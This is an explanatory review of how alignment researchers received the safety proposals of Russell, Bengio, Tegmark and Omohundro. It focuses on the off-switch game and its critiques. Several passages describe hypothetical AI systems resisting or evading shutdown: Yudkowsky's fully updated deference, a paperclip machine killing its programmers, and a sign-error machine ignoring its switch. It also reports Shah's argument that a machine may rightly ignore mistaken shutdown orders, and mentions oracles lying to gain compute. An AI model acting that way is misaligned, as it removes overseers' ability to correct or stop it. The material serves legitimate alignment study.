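# How AI alignment researchers received the research programmes of eminent late-career entrants

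## The proposals, their authors and the research already under way

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want from them. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who gives a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure it is the purpose they really want. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) start from Wiener's warning and add a textbook example in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt. The robot can collect the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. The robot works correctly, but the designer gave it the wrong goal, and a more capable robot would only pursue that goal better.

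Between 2016 and 2023, four scientists already well known for other work proposed technical answers to the alignment problem. Stuart Russell proposed assistance games, Yoshua Bengio proposed Scientist AI, and Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro together proposed provably safe AI. Most existing alignment researchers were far less well known, so the episode gives some evidence on whether researchers in a young field take up a famous newcomer's ideas or carry on as before.

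### Agents, rewards and probabilities

Russell, in *If We Succeed* (2022), defines an agent as anything that perceives and acts, which includes thermostats and corporations. In arguments about safety, the word usually refers more narrowly to a system that chooses its outputs in order to bring about outcomes. A chess program is an agent in this sense, but a weather model is not, because it produces forecasts and is not designed to favour sunshine over rain.

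Engineers often build agents by reinforcement learning. The system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule that links each situation to an action) to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Somebody has to supply the reward function, and what the system learns depends on it. Russell calls this arrangement, in which people fix the objective and the machine pursues it, the standard model of AI. He considers it a mistake for systems used outside the laboratory, because people cannot state their objectives completely and correctly. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell proposed in 1998, an algorithm observes someone's behaviour and infers the reward function that would explain it.

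Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare the model's answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind of answer they rate highly. The weakness of RLHF is that people can rate a pleasing but false answer highly.

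Russell's and Bengio's proposals also rely on the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating prior beliefs on the available data. Suppose a household robot starts with even odds that its owner prefers coffee or tea. A coffee lover makes coffee on 90% of mornings and a tea lover on 20%. If the owner makes coffee one morning, the probability that the owner is a coffee lover rises from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%, and a second morning of coffee raises it to about 95%. Nobody can do this calculation exactly for every hypothesis that might explain the whole of human writing, so a real system has to approximate.

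### Four authors and three proposals

Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) describes him as best known for *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook for AI students, which he wrote with Peter Norvig. According to a magazine article, *AI and Uncertainty*, his central idea came to him on the Paris Metro one winter evening in 2014. He was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on his way to a choir rehearsal when it struck him that AI ought to support moments like that one. The first technical version appeared in June 2016, in the paper he wrote with Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. That August he launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

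An assistance game, which the 2016 paper called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), has two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The robot starts with a prior over the possibilities and updates it based on what the human does and says. The human therefore has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without anyone programming teaching or learning as a separate goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the robot should not copy the human's desires. A robot that sees its owner reach for coffee every morning should learn to fetch coffee, not to want a cup itself. Russell argues that, under certain assumptions, such a machine will defer to people and let them switch it off.

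Bengio made his name in deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that underlies modern AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. In a May 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, Rob Wiblin introduced him as the most cited living scientist in any field. Bengio turned to safety late in his career, and quickly. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he writes that for most of his career the results had seemed too far from human abilities for him to think about their misuse, and that he had paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI. By then he had published a first proposal, the blog post *AI Scientists* of 7 May 2023. It drew a point-by-point response, *Annotated reply to Bengio's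 AI Scientists*, on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post.

Scientist AI would learn from much the same text as today's language models. Developers would label nearly all of it as things that somebody said, and a small remainder, such as proved theorems and scientific measurements, as true. The model would learn to explain all of this text. If thousands of people write that the Earth is flat, for example, the best explanation may be that they share a false belief. The model's core, the predictor, would give the probability that any statement is true. Bengio would first use the predictor as a guardrail that blocks another system's action when the predicted risk of harm is too high.

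*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which Bengio wrote with several co-authors, offered Scientist AI as a non-agentic alternative to AI agents, a system for explaining the world and answering questions about it. He would later build an agent out of it as well, a change of emphasis. In the 2026 interview he conceded that he could have communicated the idea better, because he had stressed the non-agentic predictor so heavily. Readers of the objections to Scientist AI therefore need to know which version the critic had in mind.

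Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who was previously known for his work in cosmology. In 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. That year he also wrote an article with Russell, Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek on superintelligent machines. His technical interest took shape in a 2018 conference talk called "Intelligible Intelligence".

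Omohundro is a computer scientist who had worked on machine learning and programming languages. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) he argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend towards some of the same behaviour, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources, because those things help with almost any goal. His 2013 paper on autonomous technology was also a source for the joint proposal in *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023).

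Their plan depends on formal verification, which uses computer-checked mathematical proofs to show that a system meets a stated specification. People would decide what a program must and must not do, AI would write the program and a proof that it complies, and hardware would run only programs that came with a valid proof. Finding such a proof can be very hard, but checking one is easy, and Tegmark and Omohundro point to a proof checker only 300 lines long. In their view, the AI that wrote the proof would therefore not need to be trustworthy.

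"Late-career entrant" is a loose label. It fits Bengio well but Omohundro badly, since Omohundro's paper on AI drives came out fifteen years before the joint proposal, when very few people worked on AI safety, and he has a fair claim to be one of the field's early members. Russell is somewhere between the two. Chace, in *Stuart Russell's talk at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risks*, notes that the last chapter of the 1994 textbook was already titled "What if we succeed?", and assistance games grew directly out of the inverse reinforcement learning that Russell had worked on since the 1990s. All four, however, had established reputations in other work before putting forward a technical plan for safe AI.

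The plans overlap too. Russell, in the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), recommended that computers refuse to run software without a proof of safety, which is close to Tegmark and Omohundro's central proposal. More importantly, all the authors doubt that anyone can build a powerful system first and make it safe afterwards. Russell compared this to waiting for an alien spaceship to land and then trying to make its contents safe for humanity. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that companies patching their models were in a game of cat and mouse in which the mouse keeps growing, though he added that nobody, himself included, can guarantee that the patches will fail. Tegmark and Omohundro call the fine-tuning of neural networks valuable but inadequate. The authors were in effect telling many alignment researchers that their current work would not be enough.

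### What most researchers were doing instead

That current work consists mostly of empirical agendas, meaning safety research that trains, tests, monitors or inspects existing AI models. In post-training, developers use RLHF and related methods to adjust a pretrained model until it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the network's internal activity represents. Evaluation teams test what a model can do and whether it will deceive or cheat when given the opportunity. Monitoring means watching a model's actions and written reasoning while it works, to catch harmful behaviour that training did not remove.

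Most researchers came to these agendas because of language models, for fairly practical reasons. The models already exist, and many are free to download, so a researcher can test an idea about deception on a real system and find out within a week if it is wrong. The companies that build the models also hire many safety researchers, because they need them to fix the products they are about to sell.

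Language models also made Russell's starting point seem somewhat less urgent. His first paper came out two years before the first GPT model, when a robot had few ways to learn what people wanted except a hand-written reward function or a record of human behaviour. Language models then learned from their training text roughly what people mean by ordinary requests. To many researchers, getting a machine to work out what people want began to look easier than getting it to act on that knowledge reliably. Russell's framework covers both problems, so this does not refute it.

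In 2022 Russell also thought it likely that over the coming decade AI would move away from large neural networks trained end to end, and back towards modular systems built on logic and probability. Four years later, the most capable systems are still large neural networks. Assistance games had been applied to the video game Minecraft by the time of his 2024 talk, but Russell told the audience that it was too early to ask people to throw away ChatGPT and buy an assistance-game system instead.

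Both 2023 proposals came after ChatGPT, but they treat language models in opposite ways. Bengio designed Scientist AI to reuse the data, network designs and training methods that companies already have. Tegmark and Omohundro expect neural networks to help discover algorithms and proofs, but generally not to be deployed themselves, because their inner workings look too messy to verify. They describe this view as controversial. Bengio's proposal seems to ask much less of a researcher who has spent years on language models, so one might expect it to spread more easily.

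### How to tell whether a proposal had influence

Reception, meaning what other researchers said for and against a proposal, is fairly easy to document. Influence is harder to document, but three tests help. The first is whether people outside the author's group extend the work, for example by proving something new within the framework or running experiments on it. The second is whether systems in use contain the idea. The third, and the hardest to pass, is whether researchers change what they work on because of the proposal.

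All three tests can mislead. The first excludes papers from a professor's own research centre, because students and postdocs there can produce a long run of papers on the professor's favourite idea, and those papers are mainly evidence that the centre has money. The second requires some evidence that a company's method came from the proposal, since the company may have arrived at a similar method without reading it. The third would ideally compare what researchers did with what they would have done otherwise. Usually the best substitutes are their own accounts and a count of who works on what over time.

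Fame, citations and press coverage are weaker evidence, because an eminent scientist already has them from earlier work. Bengio's enormous citation count comes overwhelmingly from deep learning. Even a citation of the safety proposal itself may be a criticism or a polite mention in an introduction.

The press is even less reliable. On 31 May 2023 the BBC reported in a web headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but Bengio says he never said this to the BBC or anyone else. The headline was about his state of mind and did not mention the technical proposal he had published three weeks earlier.

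Grants also need careful interpretation. Russell's centre opened with $5,555,550 from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of AI safety work. In a statement reproduced by Conn, Open Philanthropy said that Russell seemed more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of, and praised his reputation in the field. The first paper on assistance games was then about two months old. The funder was backing Russell himself, partly for his seniority, well before anyone could know whether other researchers would use the idea. But the money did let Russell hire PhD students and postdocs, and an eminent scientist may influence a field through the people they train, even if those people later work on something else.

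## Assistance games: the theorems and the objections

Russell's proposal came with a formal definition and a set of theorems, which gave critics exact claims to dispute. Most of the argument has been about the result that a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them switch it off. Some critics showed that this result no longer holds if the game changes slightly. Others accept the result but doubt that anyone could build a machine that meets its assumptions. A better theorem might answer the first objection, but it would not help with the second.

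### The formal definition

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define an assistance game as having a set S of possible world states, a set Aᴴ of human actions and a set Aᴿ of robot actions. A transition rule T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions. The reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) gives a number for each combination of state and actions. It depends on a parameter θ, which stands for whatever the robot does not know about the human's preferences. A prior P₀ gives the probability of each starting state and each value of θ, and γ discounts later rewards, as in reinforcement learning.

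The starting state and θ are drawn at random, and only the human sees θ. At each step both players see the state, choose actions, observe what the other did and receive the same reward. θ stays fixed throughout, so the model doesn't cover people who change their minds about what they want.

An example from the same paper shows why a human in this game would teach the robot. The human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00, so on her own she would make two staples. But the robot would then conclude that she wants staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own items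 and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the optimal solution she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

Finding the best pair of strategies is hard, but easier than in most games where players hold private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an assistance game reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see the whole state. The robot needs to remember only the current state and its current probabilities for θ, not the full history. The reduction assumes that the human and robot can agree on a joint plan in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede is infeasible with real people.

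They also prove that once the robot can learn nothing more, it should maximise the reward for the average value of θ under its current beliefs. It then behaves like an ordinary machine with a fixed objective. Russell's critics later emphasised this heavily.

### Why an uncertain machine defers

The shutdown problem goes back to Omohundro's 2008 argument that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to protect itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an action worth U to the human, but it does not know U, which may be negative. It can act at once, bypassing the switch, for a payoff of U; switch itself off, for a payoff of 0; or defer, by proposing the action and waiting for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

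Suppose that the human knows U and allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. Deferring then pays U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, which is max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must be true on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the best the robot can do without deferring. If the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, the left side is strictly larger, so deferring is the single best choice. This holds even if the robot is 99% sure the action is good, and nobody has to program it to respect the switch.

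The argument works only because the human's decision carries information about U. If the robot treated a shutdown as a random event and expected to stay on with probability p, waiting would have an expected value of p × E[U], which is never higher than the better of acting and switching off. A conventional machine with a fixed reward function has a similar problem. It takes U as known, so a human with a switch can only interfere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of U has a reason to avoid deferring unless the human is perfectly rational.

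### What happens when people make mistakes

Deferring to a human can be the machine's best choice even when the human sometimes misjudges actions. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the human judges it wrongly 5% of the time. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine defers, the human allows a good action 95% of the time and a bad one 5% of the time, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 20 = 5.3, more than either alternative.

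The answer changes as the machine becomes more confident:

| Probability that the action is worth +10 | Act at once | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2.00 | 0 | 5.30 |
| 0.90 | 7.00 | 0 | 8.45 |
| 0.98 | 9.40 | 0 | 9.29 |

Deferring helps when the human blocks a bad action and hurts when the human blocks a good one. If the probability that the action is good is 0.98, the help is worth 0.02 × 0.95 × 20 = 0.38 and the harm is 0.98 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.49, so the machine stops deferring. The break-even probability is about 97.4%. It rises to 99.5% if the human errs only 1% of the time, or to 99.97% if the human still errs 5% of the time but the bad outcome is −2,000 instead of −20. A machine of this kind would therefore keep deferring for longer when a mistake would be very harmful.

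Ordinary learning can take the machine past the break-even point. Suppose it has asked about this action before, and the human's mistakes are independent. One earlier approval raises the probability from 60% to 96.6%, and the machine still asks. A second raises it to 99.8%, and the machine stops asking.

None of this came as news to Russell's group. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and they argue that such a car should not offer its passenger an off switch. They also prove a general version of the trade-off. If the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

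Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

where π′ measures how strongly the human's approval responds to the true value of the action, and C is the event that the human overrules the machine's best guess. More uncertainty favours deferring, and a human whose decisions have little to do with U counts against it. Designers cannot simply turn the uncertainty up, because a machine that is far too unsure of what people want is not much use to them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, cited here as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), extended the model to other kinds of human irrationality, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that with an imperfect human some uncertainty is necessary if the machine is to leave its switch alone. It is not sufficient, as the 0.98 row of the table shows.

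*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) shows that even a small chance of a misleading answer can be enough to stop a robot from asking a human before it acts. Neth, a philosopher, borrows an example from Russell in which a robot called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. In Russell's version, Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to Alice. Booking is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18 if her answers are reliable, so Rob would still ask if 30% of them were misleading. Neth makes Rob more confident by changing the range to −10 to 90. Booking is then worth 40 and asking 40.5, so Rob stops asking once the chance of a misleading answer passes about 1.2%. Alice's answer could be misleading even if she isn't foolish, because Rob might mishear her or she might be deceiving herself about what she wants.

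Neth also points out that deferring is different from learning. Under standard assumptions, free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to this result. But a machine that defers also gives up the option of going ahead after Alice says no. By its own estimate, it may do better to hear her answer and keep the final decision. The game was supposed to spare designers from writing down a correct reward function. If deference depends on the machine's prior, they have to write down a correct prior instead, and Neth sees no reason to think this is easier.

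### When the machine knows things the human does not

*The Off-Switch Game* assumes that the human knows everything that matters about the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (AAAI conference, 2025), by Garber, Subramani and colleagues including Russell, drops this assumption. It keeps the human perfectly rational but gives the human and the machine different information.

In their main example a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The machine writes code that suits either the old version or the new one, and only the machine knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

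| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the person does best to refuse when she has version 1.0, where the average payoff from running the code is −1, and to agree when she has version 2.0, where it is +2. Their average payoff is then 1 overall. They do better if the machine runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code. That raises the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 7/4, and no plan does better. So a machine that shares a perfectly rational person's goals will sometimes act without asking her, and in one case out of four it will run code that she would have stopped if she had known everything.

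Garber and colleagues recover the original theorem as a special case. The machine can always defer if it has no useful information that the human lacks, and it never needs to defer if the human has no useful information that it lacks. Between these extremes, giving the human more information or the machine less can make the machine defer less. Even letting the two exchange short messages can reduce deference, because it makes possible new joint plans in which the machine sometimes acts alone. A company therefore could not assume that giving its overseers a little more information would make a system defer to them more.

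This is the most damaging result for the formal argument, because people worry about shutdown mainly with machines that know more than humans do. It also came from Russell's own centre, so insiders as well as outsiders were testing the theorem's limits. Garber and colleagues mention a further limit, which Freedman and Gleave found in 2022. The main results hold only if asking for human feedback has no downside. In the example above, with the action 98% likely to be good, even a human who never made mistakes would improve the outcome by only 0.4. If the downside of asking were greater than that, the machine would not ask.

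### Fully updated deference

The objection that alignment researchers cite most often comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation. Yudkowsky points out that the machine may have an option the off-switch game leaves out. It can avoid being shut down, find out what people want by some other means, and then act on that knowledge.

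The worked example shows why this could be attractive. With a 60% chance that the action is good, deferring to a human who errs 5% of the time is worth 5.3. If the machine could find out for certain whether the action is good, it would act only in the good cases, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. So a machine that is still uncertain, but expects its own investigation to settle the question, does better to bypass the human whenever investigating lowers its payoff by less than 0.7.

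Yudkowsky's *Problem of fully updated deference*, on the technical explainer website Arbital, gives a fuller version. A machine assigns each of three goals a one-third probability of being the right one. It starts to pursue one, sees its programmers reach for the off switch, and concludes that this goal was wrong. The other two now have a probability of 50% each. The machine could pick one of them, look for a compromise, or shut down and let people pursue the right goal themselves. If the best compromise would score 50 under either goal and people would score 70, the machine should shut down. But it might score 100 if it stayed on, worked out which goal was right and pursued it with its greater abilities.

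Arbital explains why making the machine believe that it can never find out which goal is right would not fix the problem. The machine shuts down only because it thinks people know the right goal and will act on it, but then it can learn the goal by watching them. If nothing could settle the question, the machine would average over the remaining possibilities and treat the average as a fixed goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already proved much the same thing in 2016.

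The objection takes its name from the end point at which the machine has fully updated, meaning it has learned all it expects to learn and has no further reason to defer. Nobody needs to switch it off if its final view of human wishes is correct, but if that view is badly wrong, people will want to switch it off and the machine will resist. A machine that can foresee where its learning will lead has a reason to resist from the beginning.

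The blogger Scott Alexander brought the dispute to a wider audience in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). In his version, programmers try to make a machine care about what humans want but only partly succeed. It wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, which it does not know, so in a sense it is uncertain about human preferences. The programmers argue that it should let them shut it down because they know the colour. The machine asks them what it is, they say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips. It was uncertain only about the colour, not about whether people wanted a universe of paperclips.

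Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They note in their conclusion that the human's decision is the only source of information in their game, and that a robot with other sources might have a reason to disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Yudkowsky's objection therefore shows the theorem's limits without refuting it. The theorem covers a single decision, and little follows from it about a machine that can plan what it learns.

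### Russell's replies

Alexander sent the essay to both sides and published replies from Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell thought the paperclip story misunderstood the proposal. He argued that a machine could be certain that people want paperclips only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero, which no sensible designer would do. With a broad prior, the machine would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing.

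Russell also argued that staying switched on to gather more information is an action, so the off-switch theorem applies to it. The machine should announce that it intends to keep observing and let people veto this, unless it is already certain what they will decide. This seems right if the human is perfectly rational and fully informed. In the worked example, deferring to such a human is worth 6, the same as the machine could get by finding out for itself. If the human errs, the gap of 0.7 returns and his reply is weaker.

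Yudkowsky answered that a machine can stop asking while still uncertain, once the expected value of more evidence no longer justifies collecting it, and that its remaining uncertainty then makes no difference to its behaviour. He also expects any learning rule people currently know how to write to end up so far from real human values that maximising the result would destroy everything people care about.

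Russell doubted that the error would matter so much. He argued that if the machine's utility function were 0.1% wrong, in the sense that people got at least 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still do much better than they could without help. That is true, but it defines the error by how well things turn out, which is the point in dispute. A utility function could match people's wishes in nearly every ordinary situation and still give its highest score to a terrible outcome that never comes up in ordinary situations.

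Researchers also disagreed about whether learning preferences makes the problem easier. Alexander had written that designers who cannot write down human preferences will not be able to write down the rules for learning them either, so the difficulty has only moved from the preferences to the rules. Russell compared this to finding the square root of a number with a trillion digits. Nobody can do it in their head, but people can write a short algorithm and prove that it works, and nobody would say that the algorithm had merely moved the problem. Yudkowsky accepted that a rule for learning preferences is probably far simpler than the preferences themselves. But he said that this helps people build a machine they never need to stop, without helping them stop one that has gone wrong.

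Alexander declined to pick a winner, but suggested that the two men's underlying disagreement was about whether a machine could misunderstand human wishes in a way that nobody could correct. Yudkowsky is right if it could, and otherwise Russell is. Neither man offered evidence on how badly a realistic machine would misunderstand those wishes.

### Whether a machine should ever refuse to shut down

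Both men assumed that people would want to keep control of the switch. Rohin Shah, who did a PhD at Berkeley with Russell as one of his advisers and later worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, does not think resisting a shutdown is always a fault. A toddler in a rage may wish its parents were dead, but parents who care about the toddler will not kill themselves, because that would be terrible for the child. Similarly, a machine that really understood what people wanted might be right to ignore a shutdown order given by mistake.

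Shah is also relaxed about the machine eventually settling on a fixed goal. Fixed goals seem dangerous because designers are likely to leave out something important, but a machine in an assistance game would take a long time to settle on one. If it expected to have billions of years to use the universe well, spending a thousand years on one question about human values would use about a millionth of that time. The delay would be worthwhile if it had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the result.

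Russell's group had made a milder case for disobedience in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017). Their example is a self-driving car that should hand over control when its owner thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. They prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person giving the orders is perfectly rational. With anyone else, a robot that works out what the person wants will sometimes disobey and will do better on average than one that always obeys.

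The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of the person. Milli and colleagues did not expect any real robot to have one, and they advised designers to err on the side of obedience in the meantime. Shah's defence depends on the same assumption. He accepts that a machine with a slightly wrong model might leave people very little margin for safety, though he doubts that a small error would easily produce a model in which people do not mind being murdered.

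### When the machine's model is wrong

Ryan Carey had worked through this danger in detail five years before Alexander's essay. Suppose a programmer's sign error makes the machine in the worked example read the −20 outcome as +20. The machine now assigns positive values to both outcomes, so it treats any human objection as a mistake. It values acting at 14 and deferring at only 13.3, although the true value of acting is still −2.

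*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey 2017), which MIRI supported, uses a slightly larger game. The machine chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky route worth either 2 or −50, with equal odds. Its reward function has a 10% chance of containing a sign error, in which case the machine values the −50 outcome at +54 and takes the risky route whatever the human says. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the 2 she can gain at best. A shutdown button placed along the risky route makes no difference, because the faulty machine has no incentive to obey it.

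The earlier theorems do not apply here, because they assume that the machine updates correctly from a correct starting point. Carey objects that people need an off switch most when that assumption has failed. Programming the machine to obey the switch unconditionally raises the human's expected utility to 0.9, but only if the machine cannot find a way to bypass the button. Rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown does not work well either. If the reward is large, even a machine that is working properly will switch itself off to get it. If the reward exactly offsets what the machine loses by shutting down, the slightest benefit from dismantling the button will be enough to make the machine do it.

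Carey would prefer a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough to verify rigorously, that works even when the rest of the system is full of mistakes. This partly resembles Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, but requires a proof about only one component. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game, so the criticism is of relying on uncertainty for safety, not of the framework. *Human Control* (2023) later gave conditions under which a machine in an assistance game is sure to respect shutdown. They include that the human never asks for an unneeded shutdown, which few people would manage every time, and that the machine knows what the human has observed.

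Milli and colleagues had tried to make wrong models less dangerous. In their simulations, a robot whose model left out something people cared about was less obedient than it should have been, while one whose model included irrelevant extras was more obedient. They therefore recommended including too much in a model rather than too little. They also proposed a trial period in which the robot follows orders and checks how well it can predict them. If it predicts badly, it goes on obeying. Carey found a case where this check fails. A robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one, and gives both the same name, will predict the human's orders perfectly, pass the trial and then choose the bad action every time.

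### Why behaviour does not reveal preferences

There may be no way to find the correct model of a human being from behaviour alone, whereas programmers can fix a sign error if they find it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats a person as a reward function, which is what they want, and a planner, which turns what they want into behaviour and includes all their biases and mistakes. A machine observes only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

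Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Someone who drinks coffee every morning may like coffee and be good at getting it, hate coffee and be perfectly bad at avoiding it, or care about nothing and drink it out of habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching for longer does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a machine with complete knowledge of how the person would behave in every situation could not tell which explanation is right.

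Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this problem cannot be solved the way scientists usually solve such problems, by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. The reasonable account of a person, with real preferences and a long list of particular biases, is complicated. Some absurd accounts are simpler, including the one in which the person wants nothing. And for every reasonable account there is an equally simple one with all the preferences reversed. Designers have to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake, because observation cannot supply them.

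People make such assumptions all the time, and they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as a sign that people share the assumptions a machine would need. So the result doesn't rule out machines learning what people want, but it does mean that a machine needs a good account of how preferences lead to behaviour as well as Russell's broad prior over preferences. If that account is wrong, more data may only make the machine more confident in the wrong answer, and in the off-switch argument, a machine like that would stop deferring.

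### Whether anyone could build one

Shah's second judgement is about engineering, and it is the main reason he does not work on assistance games. In deep learning, training searches through an enormous number of possible programs, stored as the weights of a neural network, for one that does well on the training examples. Nobody writes the program's reasoning. The off-switch argument applies only if the program keeps track of what people might want and narrows this down by observing them. Developers can check the program's behaviour on their examples, but many different programs would behave the same way there, and only some of them reason like this.

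Anyone who tries to make sure that training finds the right kind of program soon ends up working on the same problems as other alignment researchers. Shah regards the assistance game as a good mathematical statement of what people want from AI, but thinks it leaves open how to achieve that. He would have been excited about the approach if powerful AI had looked likely to come from explicit planning and search. In a 2020 paper, he and several co-authors argued that assistance games were preferable to RLHF.

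Russell answered a similar complaint in Alexander's essay by saying that it applies only to systems made purely by deep learning. He said future systems might combine neural networks with parts that people can program directly, either because this works better or because developers choose it for safety. His example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, which searches through possible moves much as older programs did. Yudkowsky granted that people can aim such a system at a clear goal in a closed world whose rules they know, but said they do not know how to aim it at something in the outside world. For example, they can reward a system when its webcam shows paperclips, but the system could get the reward by tampering with the picture.

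The case for combined systems has become a little stronger since then. AssistanceZero, which *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes as the first scalable approach to solving assistance games, can help a player build in Minecraft when there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. But Minecraft is a closed world with known rules, so the result doesn't answer Yudkowsky's point about the world outside.

Machines as companies now build them also may not be uncertain about their goals in the required way. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures, without proof, that their goals are usually settled. It also takes seriously a rival idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that training which rewards deference could make deference stable. If so, a machine might let people switch it off without following anything like Russell's argument.

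Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) starts from the game that Garber and colleagues defined and gives the machine several separate objectives in strict order of priority, so that no gain on a lower one can make up for a loss on a higher one. The formal definitions cover a working off switch, truthfulness and avoiding irreversible harm. Nayebi proves that a machine with these objectives accepts correction in an adapted version of the game. The proof does not require the machine to be uncertain about what people want.

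## Scientist AI: the safety argument and the objections

Russell wanted machines to act for people while remaining unsure of what people want. Bengio first proposed keeping the uncertainty but building a system that doesn't act. A system that only explains and predicts needs no goal, so nobody has to worry about giving it the wrong one. In his 2023 essay *AI Scientists*, Bengio wrote that this might "completely avoid the issue of AI alignment", but three years later he was planning to build an agent on top of such a system.

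### The older debate about tools and oracles

Alignment researchers had argued about systems of this kind for over a decade. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI", which would work like Google Maps, suggesting a route and leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. Other researchers studied oracles, systems that only answer questions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe earlier work on oracles as an attempt to contain a superintelligence that already exists. They want to train the system so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences in the first place.

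Sceptics doubted that tools would stay harmless, or that people would be content with them. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would win customers because they get things done, and would learn better because they can choose what to look at and what to try. Anyone could turn an oracle into an agent by asking which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. And if developers reward an oracle for accurate predictions, it has a reason to make the world easier to predict. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that such an oracle might lie to get more computing power, or even want people dead, because a world without them would be simpler to forecast. He attributes this to the reward, and thinks earlier researchers were wrong to assume that an oracle has to learn from one. His system would learn only by explaining existing data.

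LessWrong users compared Bengio's essay to tool AI within a day of its publication. Another early complaint was that a tool that is safe in itself can still do great harm if bad people use it. Bengio has never disputed this. The essay has a section on the political problem, and by 2026 he thought a dictatorship built on AI was probably more likely than an accidental loss of control.

### From the essay to the theorem

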